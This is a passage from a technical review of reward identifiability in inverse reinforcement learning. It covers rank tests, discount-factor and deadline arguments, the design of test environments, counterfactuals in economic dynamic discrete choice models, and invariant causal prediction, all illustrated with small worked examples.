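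The Q-values show how the separation works. As a function of the discount factor γ, the better action in each state beats the other by these amounts:

| State | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (going rather than staying) | γ | 1 − γ |
| B (staying rather than going) | 1 + γ | 2 − γ |

The two columns agree only at γ = 0.5, the discount factor used to construct Reward 2 by shaping. At γ = 0.9, going from A is worth 0.9 more than staying under Reward 1 but only 0.1 more under Reward 2. With λ = 1, a softmax agent therefore goes about 71% of the time under Reward 1 and 52% under Reward 2.

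By contrast, a greedy agent always goes from A and stays in B under either reward, because every entry in the table is positive for any γ between 0 and 1. Changing the discount factor therefore cannot reveal which of the two rewards the agent has, even though the pair of environments passes the rank test.

Cao and colleagues tested the softmax result on a random problem with 10 states and five actions. Using only the agent's policy for a discount factor of 0.95, they found rewards that reproduced its behaviour almost perfectly but were not the true reward. Adding the policy for a discount factor of 0.25 let them recover the true reward up to a constant from each of six random starting points, apart from small numerical errors. They also proved that a change of discount factor is always enough to identify the reward in control problems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward.

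So some of this identification comes entirely from choice frequencies, and a real model's frequencies may not measure its preferences. Rolland and colleagues show that the same rank test holds without the exact softmax form, if the agent's bonus for randomness is any other strongly convex function of its policy and the observer knows which one. The test does not hold for a greedy agent, or for an "epsilon-greedy" agent, which takes the best action except for a fixed share of random moves. An epsilon-greedy agent's choice frequencies are the same whether its best action is slightly better or vastly better.

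Even the choice between two softmax rules matters. Cao and colleagues study an agent whose value estimates include a bonus for randomness in its future actions. At γ = 0.9, this agent leaves A about 67% of the time under Reward 1 and 42% under Reward 2. An observer who ignored the bonus would conclude from the 42% that the agent prefers staying in A to leaving.

Worse, the equations can give a unique answer that is wrong. Suppose an epsilon-greedy agent acts identically under two discount factors, as it would in the two-state environment with either reward. An observer who mistakes it for a softmax agent will set the two policies equal in the equations. If the pair of environments passes the rank test, the only solutions give every state the same value, so the observer will conclude that the agent is short-sighted, even if it is planning to reach B.

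The same would happen if a network with fixed weights failed to detect a change of dynamics and behaved as before. The theorems exclude this case by assuming the agent behaves optimally in both environments.

### Variables that no action can influence

Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state contains an exogenous variable, an observer can't recover the reward up to a constant, however many environments with different dynamics they see the agent act in. A variable is exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. The weather is an example for most agents. The result holds even if the variable behaves differently in each environment.

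Suppose a delivery robot's reward includes a bonus of 5 for every step on which it rains. The robot will respond to rain if it slows travel or changes the best route, but it can't make rain more or less likely. The bonus therefore adds the same expected amount to the value of every action and never affects the robot's choices. The robot would make the same deliveries if the bonus were a penalty. Making the simulated climate wetter doesn't reveal the bonus, because the robot still can't affect the rain. Each possible value of the exogenous variable, here the weather, has a constant like this that behavior can't determine.

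This negative result is compatible with Amin and Singh, who can recover any state-based reward because their experimenter can make any variable respond to the agent's actions. For example, a pairwise test between a rainy state and an otherwise identical dry one lets the robot control the rain, and its choice shows which it prefers. Rain is then no longer exogenous. The negative result covers only environments in which the agent cannot control the variable, however many of these the experimenter tries.

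For the same reason, the ambiguity is harmless as long as nobody gives the robot a switch. Rolland and colleagues confirmed this on a grid with wind. They could never recover the full reward, but after watching agents in four environments, they could predict behaviour under new wind patterns.

Rolland and colleagues found a larger gap in a standard economic model of how much a firm invests. The state is the firm's capital and a productivity shock it can't influence. With 20 levels of each, there are 400 states, so the test requires a rank of 799. When they compared two environments with shock volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, the rank was only 552, which leaves 248 numbers free, counting the harmless constant.

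The 20 levels of the shock explain only 20 of these. Some of the others arise because the environments differ only in the shock. Investment changes the firm's capital in the same way in both, so any shaping whose potential depends only on capital leaves behaviour unchanged in both. An exogenous variable makes full recovery of the reward impossible, but this choice of environments added much avoidable ambiguity.

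### Narrowing the list of possible rewards

An observer who can't find better environments can instead assume more about the reward. Rolland and colleagues assume the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, so the observer needs to find only the weights. The observer can then ignore any change to the reward that changing the weights couldn't produce. For example, the observer can rule out an added bonus for rain if no weighted sum of the features equals that bonus.

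With d linearly independent features, the matrix in the rank test gains d columns, one per weight, and a second set of rows requiring the reward to be a combination of the features. If the features can be combined into a reward that is the same everywhere, the rank must be 2n + d − 1, and the observer then recovers the reward up to a constant. Otherwise, a rank of 2n + d identifies the reward exactly.

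Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features made it identifiable in the investment model. The true reward is the firm's output plus its remaining capital minus its investment, so three features with weights of 1, 1 and −1 describe it. Rolland and colleagues gave the algorithm the features but not the weights. The rank was 803, exactly the 2 × 400 + 3 required, and they recovered the reward with no free constant. The same two environments had left 248 numbers undetermined when the reward could be anything.

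The improvement comes from the observer's assumptions, so it is only as reliable as the list of features. Economists can take these three features from a firm's accounts. Someone studying a trained network has no such list, and the network's learned goal may depend on a feature that nobody thought to include. With exact data, the observer could usually detect an incomplete list, because no weights would satisfy all the equations. But a fitting procedure that uses estimated frequencies will return weights regardless, and the observer would have to notice that they fit badly.

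Other assumptions can also identify the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes van der Laan and colleagues' assumption that the observer knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. This policy might be "do nothing", if doing nothing brings neither reward nor penalty. Knowing it gives one extra equation per state, exactly the number missing when the observer has seen a softmax agent in only one environment. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes instead that the reward is sparse, with few non-zero entries, or has low rank, meaning that a few simple patterns generate all of its values.

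### Passing the test by a small margin

Two environments can pass the rank test and still make the rewards very hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose "go" fails in A only 2% of the time in the second environment, instead of always. The rank is still 3, so exact frequencies would still determine the reward. But with λ = 1, a softmax agent now presses "go" in A about 62.1% of the time under Reward 1 and 62.4% under Reward 2. An observer would need to see hundreds of thousands of choices to distinguish the two rewards reliably, compared with fewer than a hundred when "go" always fails.

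Errors in the dynamics cause similar trouble, because a tiny error can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it responds to changes in different directions. The smallest corresponds to the harmless constant and is always zero in the true matrix. The second smallest, σ, shows how far the pair of environments is from failing the test. If the estimated transition matrix for each action is off by at most ε, the true environments are certain to pass if the estimated matrix satisfies

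σ > ε √(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂)

where k is the number of actions. For the two-state example, the right-hand side is simply ε. When "go" always fails in A, σ is about 0.30, so even a rough estimate of the dynamics is good enough. When it fails 2% of the time, σ is about 0.005, and the observer must know the transition matrices to within that margin. Halving ε takes roughly four times as many observed transitions.

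A pair of environments that certainly passes the identifiability test may still give poor estimates of the reward. Cao and colleagues note that the reliability of the recovered reward depends on the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest. When this ratio is large, small errors in the observed frequencies become large errors in the reward.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the same problem geometrically. In each environment, the shaping changes form a subspace of all possible changes to the reward, and an observer comparing two environments wants their subspaces to overlap as little as possible. Principal angles measure how far apart the subspaces are. The first angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant changes. The larger the second angle, the better the recovered reward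 carries over to a new environment. This angle gives a precise meaning to Cao and colleagues' requirement that the environments be "sufficiently different".

### Agents with a deadline

An agent that knows when its task will end can reveal its reward in a single environment. It weighs future rewards heavily when many steps remain, but considers only the immediate reward on the last step. Observing it with different amounts of time left therefore provides some of the information that changing the discount factor would.

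Suppose a softmax agent in the two-state environment doesn't care about anything that happens after the last step. If it is in A on that step, then with Reward 1 it would earn nothing by moving to B, because it wouldn't be there long enough, so it presses "go" half the time. With Reward 2 and λ = 1, it presses "go" about 73% of the time. These are the same frequencies as when the experimenter disables "go".

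Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when an agent's behaviour is enough to identify its reward. They study softmax agents that value randomness, in environments where each action has one certain outcome and the agent always starts in the same state. An observer can then always tell from the agent's behaviour how much more it values one complete path than another. To infer the rewards of single actions from these differences, the observer needs sufficiently varied paths.

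Kim and colleagues prove that, if the agent can get from any state and action to any other, a long enough deadline determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the environment is aperiodic. An environment is aperiodic when no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop the agent can travel. If the agent could only alternate between states A and B, every loop would have an even length, so the environment would be periodic. The agent could never spend more time in A by spending less in B, so adding a reward in A and a suitable penalty in B would not change its choices.

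One state where the agent can stay put is enough to make such an environment aperiodic, because staying is a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values to design a maze where the mouse can stand still.

Random outcomes make the problem harder. If every action sends the agent to a random state with equal probabilities, its choices can't reveal which state it prefers. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random dynamics, provided that the agent can reach every state at some common time and that its possible plans differ enough in how long they keep it in each state. They also warn that the observer must watch many separate episodes, because the agent's policy now changes with every step. If the agent can't tell how much time is left, it can't adjust to the deadline, so observers would learn no more about its reward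 from its last step than from its first.

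## Choosing test environments and knowing when to stop

A tester usually has a fixed list of environments, such as the levels of a game or the settings of a simulator, and can run only some of them. The tester has to decide which environment to try next and when another run is no longer worthwhile. Both decisions depend on which rewards still fit the agent's behaviour.

### Eliminating as many rewards as possible

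For greedy agents, Amin and Singh treat the rewards that still fit the agent's behaviour as a region and try to shrink it quickly. They measure the region by its volume or, if the tester considers some rewards more likely than others, by its total probability. For each candidate environment, the tester works out what the agent might do under each remaining reward and how much of the region each behaviour would eliminate. The tester then picks the environment whose least informative outcome eliminates the most.

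Suppose eight equally likely rewards remain. In one maze, seven of them would send the agent left and the eighth would send it right. In another, four would send it left and four right. The first maze might eliminate seven rewards or only one. The second always eliminates four, so the rule picks it.

Under this rule, the tester plans only one experiment ahead, but Amin and Singh prove that the tester loses little by taking the biggest reduction first, because a given result never eliminates more of the region late in the series than it would have earlier. If some strategy is certain to eliminate a given share of the probability with n experiments, the rule comes within ε of that share after at most n ln(1/ε) experiments. To come within 1% of the best five-experiment strategy, it needs at most about 23 experiments. The comparison covers only strategies that use the same list of environments.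 If no environment on the list separates two rewards, the rule can't separate them either.

Amin and Singh tried the rule on the 10-by-10 mazes where even their best single-maze method had misjudged a square's reward by more than 5. After 25 mazes chosen by the rule, the largest error was about 0.27, compared with about 0.97 for the better of two ways of picking mazes at random. Only the larger error is big enough to miss one of the squares worth 1 altogether. The rule needed 16 mazes to match what random choice achieved in 25, by which point random choice had almost stopped improving. The rule helped even though Amin and Singh gave it only ten random mazes to choose from in each round and estimated the volumes from samples.

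### Testing where mistakes would cost most

Volume counts every difference between rewards, including differences that never affect a decision. If no sensible route in any available maze passes through a certain square, the tester gains little by learning what that square is worth. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose environments by regret, the reward that an agent loses by following some policy instead of the best one. The tester assigns a probability to each possible reward and picks the environment T that achieves

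max_T min_π E_R[V\*(R,T) − V(π,R,T)]

V\*(R,T) is the most reward an agent could get in environment T if its reward function were R, V(π,R,T) is the reward policy π would get there, and E_R averages over the possible reward functions. The rule picks the environment where even the best compromise policy has a high expected loss.

Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be in the left room or the right room. If an agent has time to enter only one room, the best policy misses the prize half the time, so the expected regret is 0.5. If it has time to search both and delay costs nothing, the regret is 0. The rule therefore selects the environment where the agent can enter only one room. If both rooms are locked, the regret is also 0 because no policy can get the prize, so the rule avoids impossible tasks too.

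Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the rule in a maze with three goal squares worth 1 each and lava squares worth −1. The tester could add, move or remove obstacles, and watched an expert make two runs in each maze. Three mazes chosen with the rule were enough to locate all three goals and most of the lava. Watching the expert in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal, and three random mazes also failed to reveal all the goals.

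Choosing environments by regret had mixed results in simulations with continuous movement. The researchers inferred a reward from 50 expert runs, used it to train new agents in ten unfamiliar environments, and scored them on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's. Choosing by regret led to scores of 71 in a maze and 69 for a swimming robot, compared with 53 in both tasks for random choice. For a hopping robot and a running robot, the scores were 52 and 35 with regret and 56 and 40 with random choice, differences within the margin of error. Using expert runs from a single environment led to scores of only 34 and 16. For these two robots, using several environments helped, but choosing them by regret instead of at random had no measurable benefit.

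The swimming robot also shows how a set of test environments can fail. A policy that copied the expert's actions scored 130, more than an agent trained on any inferred reward. The changes to gravity and to the robot's body evidently didn't require different behaviour, so they could reveal little about its goal.

### Measuring information by curvature

Villin and colleagues measure an environment's informativeness by how much the agent's behaviour there would change if its reward changed slightly. They study softmax agents that act for a fixed number of steps and whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let θ be the list of weights and V\*(θ) the most such an agent can earn in an environment, including its bonus for randomness. The slope of V\* is the amount of each feature the agent collects on average. The curvature of V\*, which they use to measure informativeness, is how quickly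 these amounts change with the weights.

When an agent with λ = 1 chooses between one action worth r and another worth 0, V\* = log(eʳ + 1). The slope of V\* in r is the probability p that the agent takes the first action, and the curvature is p(1 − p). When r is 0, p is 0.5 and the curvature is 0.25. When r is 4, p is about 0.98 and the curvature is about 0.018, so an observer needs about 14 times as many choices to estimate r equally well. Close decisions are therefore the most informative. Adding the same amount to both actions raises V\* linearly, so the curvature in that direction is zero and no number of choices can reveal the amount added. The same is true of potential shaping.

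The curvature depends on the agent's true reward, which the observer is trying to find. Villin and colleagues therefore start with a warm-up phase, in which the observer runs each environment in turn until the estimated reward is good enough to give reliable curvatures. In the active phase, the observer runs the environment with the largest estimated information gain:

gain(P) = max_v (vᵀH_P v) / (vᵀH_k v)

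H_P is the curvature in environment P, H_k is the total curvature from the k rounds so far, and v is any direction in which the listed environments can reveal a change in the reward. Suppose the observer has collected 50 units of information about the reward for x and 2 about the reward for y. An environment that would add 5 units about x has a gain of 5/50, or 0.1. One that would add 1 unit about y has a gain of 1/2, or 0.5, so the method picks the second environment.

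The gain also limits how wrong the current estimate can be. Villin and colleagues measure the error in an environment by how much a policy based on the estimated reward would lose under the true reward. This loss is zero only if the estimate predicts the agent's behaviour exactly. After the warm-up, the loss in each environment is at most about its gain times a factor shared by all environments. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the environment where there is most left to learn.

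Villin and colleagues prove that the largest loss on the list falls at a rate of about

d⋆ d / N

ignoring logarithms. N is the total number of demonstrations, d is the number of independent directions of the reward that the list can reveal, and d⋆ reflects how noisy the demonstrations are compared with the information they carry. Ten times as many demonstrations make this bound about ten times smaller. The proof assumes that the warm-up takes at most half the budget and that no round collects too many demonstrations from one environment.

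The length of the list affects the warm-up but not this rate. If the observer keeps running every environment in turn, Villin and colleagues can guarantee only a rate that has the length of the list in place of d. For 1,000 environments that reveal 20 directions, that bound is 50 times larger. Both are upper bounds, so running every environment in turn may do better than guaranteed.

An environment Q that is not on the list has a second source of error:

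loss ≲ d⋆ d / N + g⊥(Q) B²

Here g⊥(Q) measures how strongly behaviour in Q depends on directions of the reward that no listed environment reveals, and B is the largest possible size of the reward's weights. More demonstrations shrink only the first term. If no listed environment lets the delivery robot affect the weather, its bonus for rain lies in one of these hidden directions. A tester's prediction for a new environment with a rain switch could then be badly wrong however many demonstrations the tester has, and only adding environments to the list could correct it.

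### When choosing carefully helps

Villin and colleagues compared their method with others on lists of ten random environments. When all ten revealed the same things about the reward, the choice of environment made no difference. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations on two other kinds of list. One kind had environments that all differed from each other to a similar degree, and the other mixed similar environments with unusual ones.

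| How the tester chose | Evenly different list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Information gain after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Regret, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One environment throughout | 0.182 | 0.244 |

On the list where the environments differed from each other by similar amounts, running them in turn did almost as well as letting the method choose, and the method ran each one about equally often. On the uneven list, the method concentrated on the environments that had much in common with the others and on the single most unusual one.

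The method reduced the number of demonstrations needed most on a list of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals. Without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100. With a warm-up, which used a third of the budget, it needed about 60. The guarantee covers only the version with a warm-up, so it doesn't apply to the 20-demonstration result. Villin and colleagues think their proof requires a longer warm-up than the method needs.

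The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. When a softmax agent can't reach a goal in an otherwise open maze, it moves in all directions equally often, which shows that the squares it can reach all have the same reward. When it can reach a goal, it heads there, so its choices reveal less about the other squares. Kleine Buening and colleagues, however, had written that unsolvable mazes yield no information, and their rule avoids them because every policy does equally well in them.

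This kind of test depends heavily on the agent using a softmax policy. A greedy agent with no goal in reach is indifferent and might do anything, so the tester would learn nothing from its behaviour. If a trained network wandered around a maze with no goal in reach, the tester couldn't be sure that it valued all the squares equally, because it might not recognise its surroundings.

For testers who can't adjust their plans as results come in, Villin and colleagues suggest choosing all the environments in advance, using the curvatures calculated for an agent with a reward of zero everywhere. They also show that the guarantees still hold if the assumed λ is wrong, but with an added error that grows with how far the agent is from optimal under that λ.

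### Tests for a short list of goals

These methods search a whole space of rewards. A tester with only a few candidate goals can use a simpler approach from research on automated planning. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) ask how to alter an environment so that an agent's goal becomes clear as early as possible. They define an environment's worst-case distinctiveness as the largest number of steps an agent can take along an optimal path before an observer can be sure which goal it is heading for.

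Suppose an agent starts at the bottom of an open grid. One goal is four squares up and two to the left, and the other is four up and two to the right. The agent can take four steps up while staying on a shortest path to both goals, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. If a wall blocks the square directly above the start, the agent must immediately step left or right, which reveals its goal. The distinctiveness falls to 0, and each goal is still six steps away. Keren, Gal and Karpas look for changes like this that remove some of the agent's actions without lengthening the shortest path to any goal.

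A tester can calculate this measure before watching the agent. A high value would have shown that the open room was a poor test, because a mouse heading for the corner might happen to pass through the cheese. The calculation assumes that the agent takes optimal paths and that its goal is on the list, so a low value doesn't protect against a goal nobody thought of.

Sometimes the tester only wants to know whether an agent has one particular reward. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for the shortest test that would answer this, and compare it to a driving test. Rolland and colleagues describe the approach as verifying that the agent's values are close to a target, rather than recovering its reward.

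Suppose a delivery robot should accept a detour of up to five steps to avoid driving over a flower bed, and the available routes have detours of 2, 4, 6 and 10 steps. The tester needs to try only the 4-step and 6-step detours, because a robot that accepts 4 extra steps would also accept 2, and one that refuses 6 would also refuse 10. A robot that passes both tests has a limit between 4 and 6 steps, which is enough to predict what it will do on all four routes. The tests don't determine the exact limit, so a new route with a detour of 5 steps would need another test.

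### Stopping before the reward is known

As with the flower bed, a tester can stop once the remaining rewards agree in the environments that matter. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a version of this for their regret rule. If the rule's regret falls to zero for every environment on the list, the probability-weighted average of the remaining rewards leads to an optimal policy in each of those environments.

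With real data, the regret rarely reaches exactly zero. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) offers a graded measure based on the worst case instead of an average. For any question the tester wants to answer, the method finds the answer whose largest possible error across the remaining rewards is smallest. Suppose the tester wants to know how much better one policy is than another by the agent's own reward, and the remaining rewards put the difference between 1 and 5. The safest answer is 3, which is wrong by at most 2, so testing can stop if the tester can tolerate an error of that size.

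Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for predicting what a softmax agent will do in a third environment after watching it in two. Let M₁₂ be the matrix from their rank test for the first two environments and M₁₂₃ the matrix for all three. With n states, every reward that fits the first two environments predicts the same behaviour in the third if and only if

rank(M₁₂) = rank(M₁₂₃) − n

Watching the agent in the third environment would therefore leave just as many numbers free as before, so the observer would learn nothing new about the reward. As with the rank test, the observer can check this before watching the agent there.

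The same reasoning works after watching only one environment. In the two-state example, the original environment leaves two numbers free, and adding the environment where "go" doesn't work in A leaves only one. Behaviour in the first environment is therefore not enough to predict behaviour in the second, which is why observing the second could distinguish Reward 1 from Reward 2.

The condition also explains why four environments were enough for prediction on the windy grid. Each wind pattern up to the fourth left fewer numbers free, but a fifth did not. Rolland and colleagues suspect that the number of environments needed depends on how many directions the wind can take. Once the count stops falling, further environments of the same kind would add nothing, but the agent's behavior in an environment where it controlled the wind could still depend on the numbers that stayed free.

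In the investment model, two environments were enough to make a prediction, even though they left 248 numbers undetermined. Rolland and colleagues found that the condition held for a third environment whose productivity shocks were 15 times as volatile as those in the more volatile of the first two.

They also prove a result about changes in the discount factor. If one action commutes with every other action, watching the agent under two discount factors is enough to predict its behaviour under any other. Two actions commute when their order makes no difference to where the agent is likely to end up. An action that always leaves the agent where it is therefore satisfies the condition. The condition is not strictly necessary, as the prediction also worked on a grid where the edges stopped the moves from commuting exactly.

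### When the reward depends on what happens next

Rolland and colleagues assume that the reward function depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues show how much the prediction relies on this assumption. They consider reward functions that can also depend on the next state, and compare two environments that differ in the effects of some actions. For any choice of average rewards for those actions in the second environment, there is a reward function that produces all of them and is indistinguishable from the true one in the first environment.

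The lever that opens the left or right door with equal probability shows why. Suppose the tester knows that pulling it is worth 1 on average. If the left door is worth x, the right door must be worth 2 − x. Now the tester adjusts the lever so that the left door opens 60% of the time. Pulling it is then worth

0.6x + 0.4(2 − x) = 0.8 + 0.2x

This comes to 10 if x is 46 and −10 if x is −54. Both values of x fit everything the agent did before the adjustment, so the tester can't predict whether the agent will still pull the lever.

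These examples need extreme rewards because the change to the lever is small. If the tester knows that every reward is between −10 and 10, x must lie between −8 and 10, and pulling the adjusted lever is worth between −0.8 and 2.8. These bounds don't settle whether the agent will pull it, but they limit the possible error. Transitions that were impossible in the first environment are a bigger problem, because their rewards had no effect there. If the tester removes a wall, the agent's earlier behaviour doesn't show how it would value passing through the gap.

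The two results are compatible, since redistribution over next states can't occur when rewards depend only on states and actions. But the tester can't assume rewards have this form just because it's convenient. If the agent values the left door at 2 and the right door at 0, pulling the lever is worth 1 before the adjustment and 1.2 afterwards. A model that assigns one fixed reward to pulling the lever would be wrong in one of the two environments.

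One solution is to treat "left door open" and "right door open" as separate states with their own rewards. This works only if the tester knows which outcomes the agent might value. Another solution is to watch the agent with the lever at two settings. If the episode ends when a door opens, this gives two equations, which are enough to find the value of both doors.

### Which predictions economists can make

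Economists have studied a closely related problem for decades. In models of dynamic discrete choice, people or firms repeatedly choose among a few options, and economists infer their payoffs from these choices. Each option's payoff includes a random shock, and if the shocks follow a certain distribution, the chooser acts as a softmax agent. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the data leave one number per state undetermined. Economists mainly want to predict behaviour after a change of policy, such as a new tax. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows when every payoff function that fits the data gives the same prediction.

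| Change | Do all rewards that fit predict the same behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Adding a known amount to the reward for an action | Yes |
| Multiplying every reward by the same known factor | Yes |
| Removing an option | Yes, if the states stay the same |
| Adding an option whose reward is a weighted average of existing ones | Yes |
| Multiplying the reward for only one action | No |
| Giving one group of agents the payoffs of another | Only in special cases |
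| Changing where actions lead | Generally not |

Potential shaping explains much of this table. In these models, any two rewards that fit the data differ by a shaping. If the tester adds the same amount to both rewards or removes an option, the rewards still differ by a shaping, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the tester multiplies the reward for only one action or changes where actions lead, the rewards generally no longer differ by a shaping.

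If the tester adds 1 to the reward for staying in A in the two-state environment, staying is worth 1 more than going under both Reward 1 and Reward 2, so both agents change their behaviour in the same way. If the tester instead doubles the rewards for "go", going from A is worth 0.5 more than staying under Reward 1 and 1 more under Reward 2, so the predictions differ.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how much the choice of environment change can matter in a study of American farmland. Landowners decide each year whether to plant crops, and switching between uses is costly. An earlier model set some of the switching costs to zero because the data on land use couldn't determine them. The researchers used resale prices of land as extra evidence and rejected that assumption. Models with and without the assumption still predicted the same response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns.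 But when the researchers raised the cost of replanting crops in both models, as a fertiliser tax might, the models predicted changes in opposite directions.

Setting an unknown payoff to zero is therefore a substantive assumption, not just a choice of units. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that this step is harmless in models of one-off choices but not in dynamic models. Methods that transfer a reward to a new environment often need a similar assumption. For example, *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the average reward of a chosen policy in each state before the transfer. If the fixed value is wrong, the prediction for the new environment may be wrong too, however much data is available.

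Better-founded restrictions can help. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published predictions about changes in market volatility are unidentified in general, but identified once the payoffs have the form the economists assumed. When no convincing restriction gives a single answer, *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* calculates the range of answers allowed by the payoffs that haven't been ruled out. A tester could do the same and stop once the range is narrow enough.

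The table can also guide the choice of tests. If every remaining reward predicts the same behaviour after a change, making that change can't show which reward is right. For a softmax agent, removing an option or adding a known reward therefore reveals nothing more about the goal, whereas changing where actions lead usually reveals more. For a greedy agent, the amount of added reward needed to change its choice shows how strong its preference was. But it is hard to add a known amount of reward for a trained network when nobody knows what it values.

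Removing an option is still useful for checking whether the network is a softmax agent, as the calculations assume. Such an agent would do the same thing next under any of the remaining rewards. If the network does something else, the assumption is wrong, and the rewards inferred from its earlier behaviour may be wrong too.

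## Separating features that training kept together

The methods described so far compare whole reward functions, but a tester often has a narrower question, such as whether a network follows the coin or the right-hand end of the level. A couple of levels that separate the two features may be enough to find out. The tester can't find out from more levels like the training ones, because those keep the two features together.

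Suppose a network that follows the coin would head towards it in 90% of levels, and a network that follows the right-hand end would head right in 90% of levels. When the coin is at the right-hand end, a run to the right has a probability of 0.9 under either goal. Seeing that run multiplies the odds between the two goals by 0.9/0.9 = 1, so even a thousand such levels would leave the odds unchanged.

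The tester puts the coin on the left, and the network still runs right. This had a probability of 0.9 if the network heads for the right-hand end and 0.1 if it heads for the coin, so the odds shift by a factor of 9 toward the right-hand end. If the same thing happens in a second level, they shift by 9 again, and odds that started even are now 81 to 1. If the network instead runs right in one level and left in the other, the two factors cancel and the odds are even again.

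The figure of 81 depends on the assumed error rate. If each goal predicted the network's move only 60% of the time, a separating level would shift the odds by a factor of 1.5, and the tester would need eleven levels with the same outcome to pass 81 to 1. The levels also have to differ, because running the same level twice adds no evidence if the network always makes the same choice in it.

Suppose next that a lamp hangs above the coin in every level, and the tester moves the two together. The tester starts with equal odds on the coin, the lamp and the right-hand end. If the network goes left in both separating levels, the odds become 81 to 81 to 1, so the coin and the lamp each have a probability of 49.7%. If it goes right both times, the odds become 1 to 1 to 81. Either way, the odds between the coin and the lamp stay even until the tester puts them in different places.

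A tester who has thought of the lamp can easily plan for it. Three levels allow eight patterns of left and right, so the tester can separate eight features by giving each its own pattern. The right-hand end is always on the right, so its pattern has to be "right, right, right". Three levels are enough to identify the feature if the network follows exactly one of the eight and never errs. Otherwise the tester needs more levels, so that any two patterns differ in several places.

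### Invariant causal prediction

A network's choice may depend on several features at once, and a tester may have only recordings of its behaviour in different places rather than control over each feature. Statisticians have a method for this situation. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the observation that if someone knows all the direct causes of an outcome, the relation between those causes and the outcome stays the same when other things change. They turn this into an algorithm:

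1. Take every possible set of predictors, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether its relation to the outcome is the same in all environments, and discard the set if it is not.
3. Report the predictors that appear in every remaining set.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, but it is an effect of braking, and the driver brakes for pedestrians.

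Suppose the driver brakes 90% of the time when there is a pedestrian ahead and 10% of the time otherwise. On the first day there is a pedestrian ahead 20% of the time, and the light always works. On the second day there is a pedestrian ahead 60% of the time, and the light fails half the times it should come on.

| Predictors | Probability of braking, day 1 | Probability of braking, day 2 | Same? |
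|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 58% | No |
| Pedestrian | 90% with, 10% without | 90% with, 10% without | Yes |
| Light | 100% if on, 0% if off | 100% if on, 41% if off | No |
| Both | 0% with a pedestrian and the light off | 82% with a pedestrian and the light off | No |

Only the set containing just the pedestrian survives, so the algorithm names the pedestrian as a cause.

With real data, each test can go wrong. If every test has at most a probability α of rejecting a set that is in fact stable, Peters and colleagues prove that

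P(reported predictors ⊆ true direct causes) ≥ 1 − α

The proof starts from the fact that the set of true causes passes its test with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, the final step can report only true causes, because a reported predictor must appear in every set that passed. The analyst doesn't need to know what changed between the environments, but the outcome must depend on its causes in the same way in every environment. The basic version also requires that no hidden variable influence both the outcome and its predictors.

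In simulations of 100 kinds of linear system, the method wrongly identified a feature as a cause at most about 5% of the time, as intended, while every other method had an error rate of 40% or more in some systems. This caution limited how often it found exactly the right set of causes. It was the best method at this in only 23 of the 100 systems, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was the best in 54. It is also slow with many features because it tests every possible set of them, and 20 features form more than a million sets.

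### Why the answer can be empty

Both changes between the two days were necessary. If pedestrians had been equally common on both days, the driver would have braked 26% of the time on each. The empty set would then have passed, and because it contains no predictors, the algorithm would have reported nothing. If the light had worked perfectly on both days, it would have predicted braking perfectly on both. The set containing only the light and the set containing only the pedestrian would then both have passed. They have no predictor in common, so the algorithm would again have reported nothing.

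Changing an effect of the outcome can rule that effect out as a cause, but finding a cause requires environments in which the cause varies. With only one environment, the analysis never identifies a cause. Splitting one set of recordings at random doesn't help, because both halves follow the same distribution. An analyst may split the recordings by something settled before the outcome, such as the time of day, but not by the outcome or its effects.

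Peters and colleagues show that, in linear systems with Gaussian noise, intervening on each predictor separately is enough to find all the direct causes. Each intervention can either fix the predictor at a value other than its average or change how much it varies. A single new environment is also enough if it changes the noise in every predictor by independent random amounts. One intervention on one predictor is enough in almost all systems where that predictor is a direct cause, all the other direct causes influence it, and it influences none of them.

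Fixing a cause at its average can fail. In one counterexample, an outcome has two causes, and the first pushes the second down by exactly as much as it pushes the outcome up. When the experimenter fixes either cause at its average, the outcome's distribution doesn't change, so the empty set passes.

Patel (2026) shows in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that, when the environments are varied enough, a set of features has a stable relation to the outcome exactly when it contains every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects. Adding an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the car, leaves the relation stable, so stability alone doesn't identify the direct causes, which are the smallest stable set.

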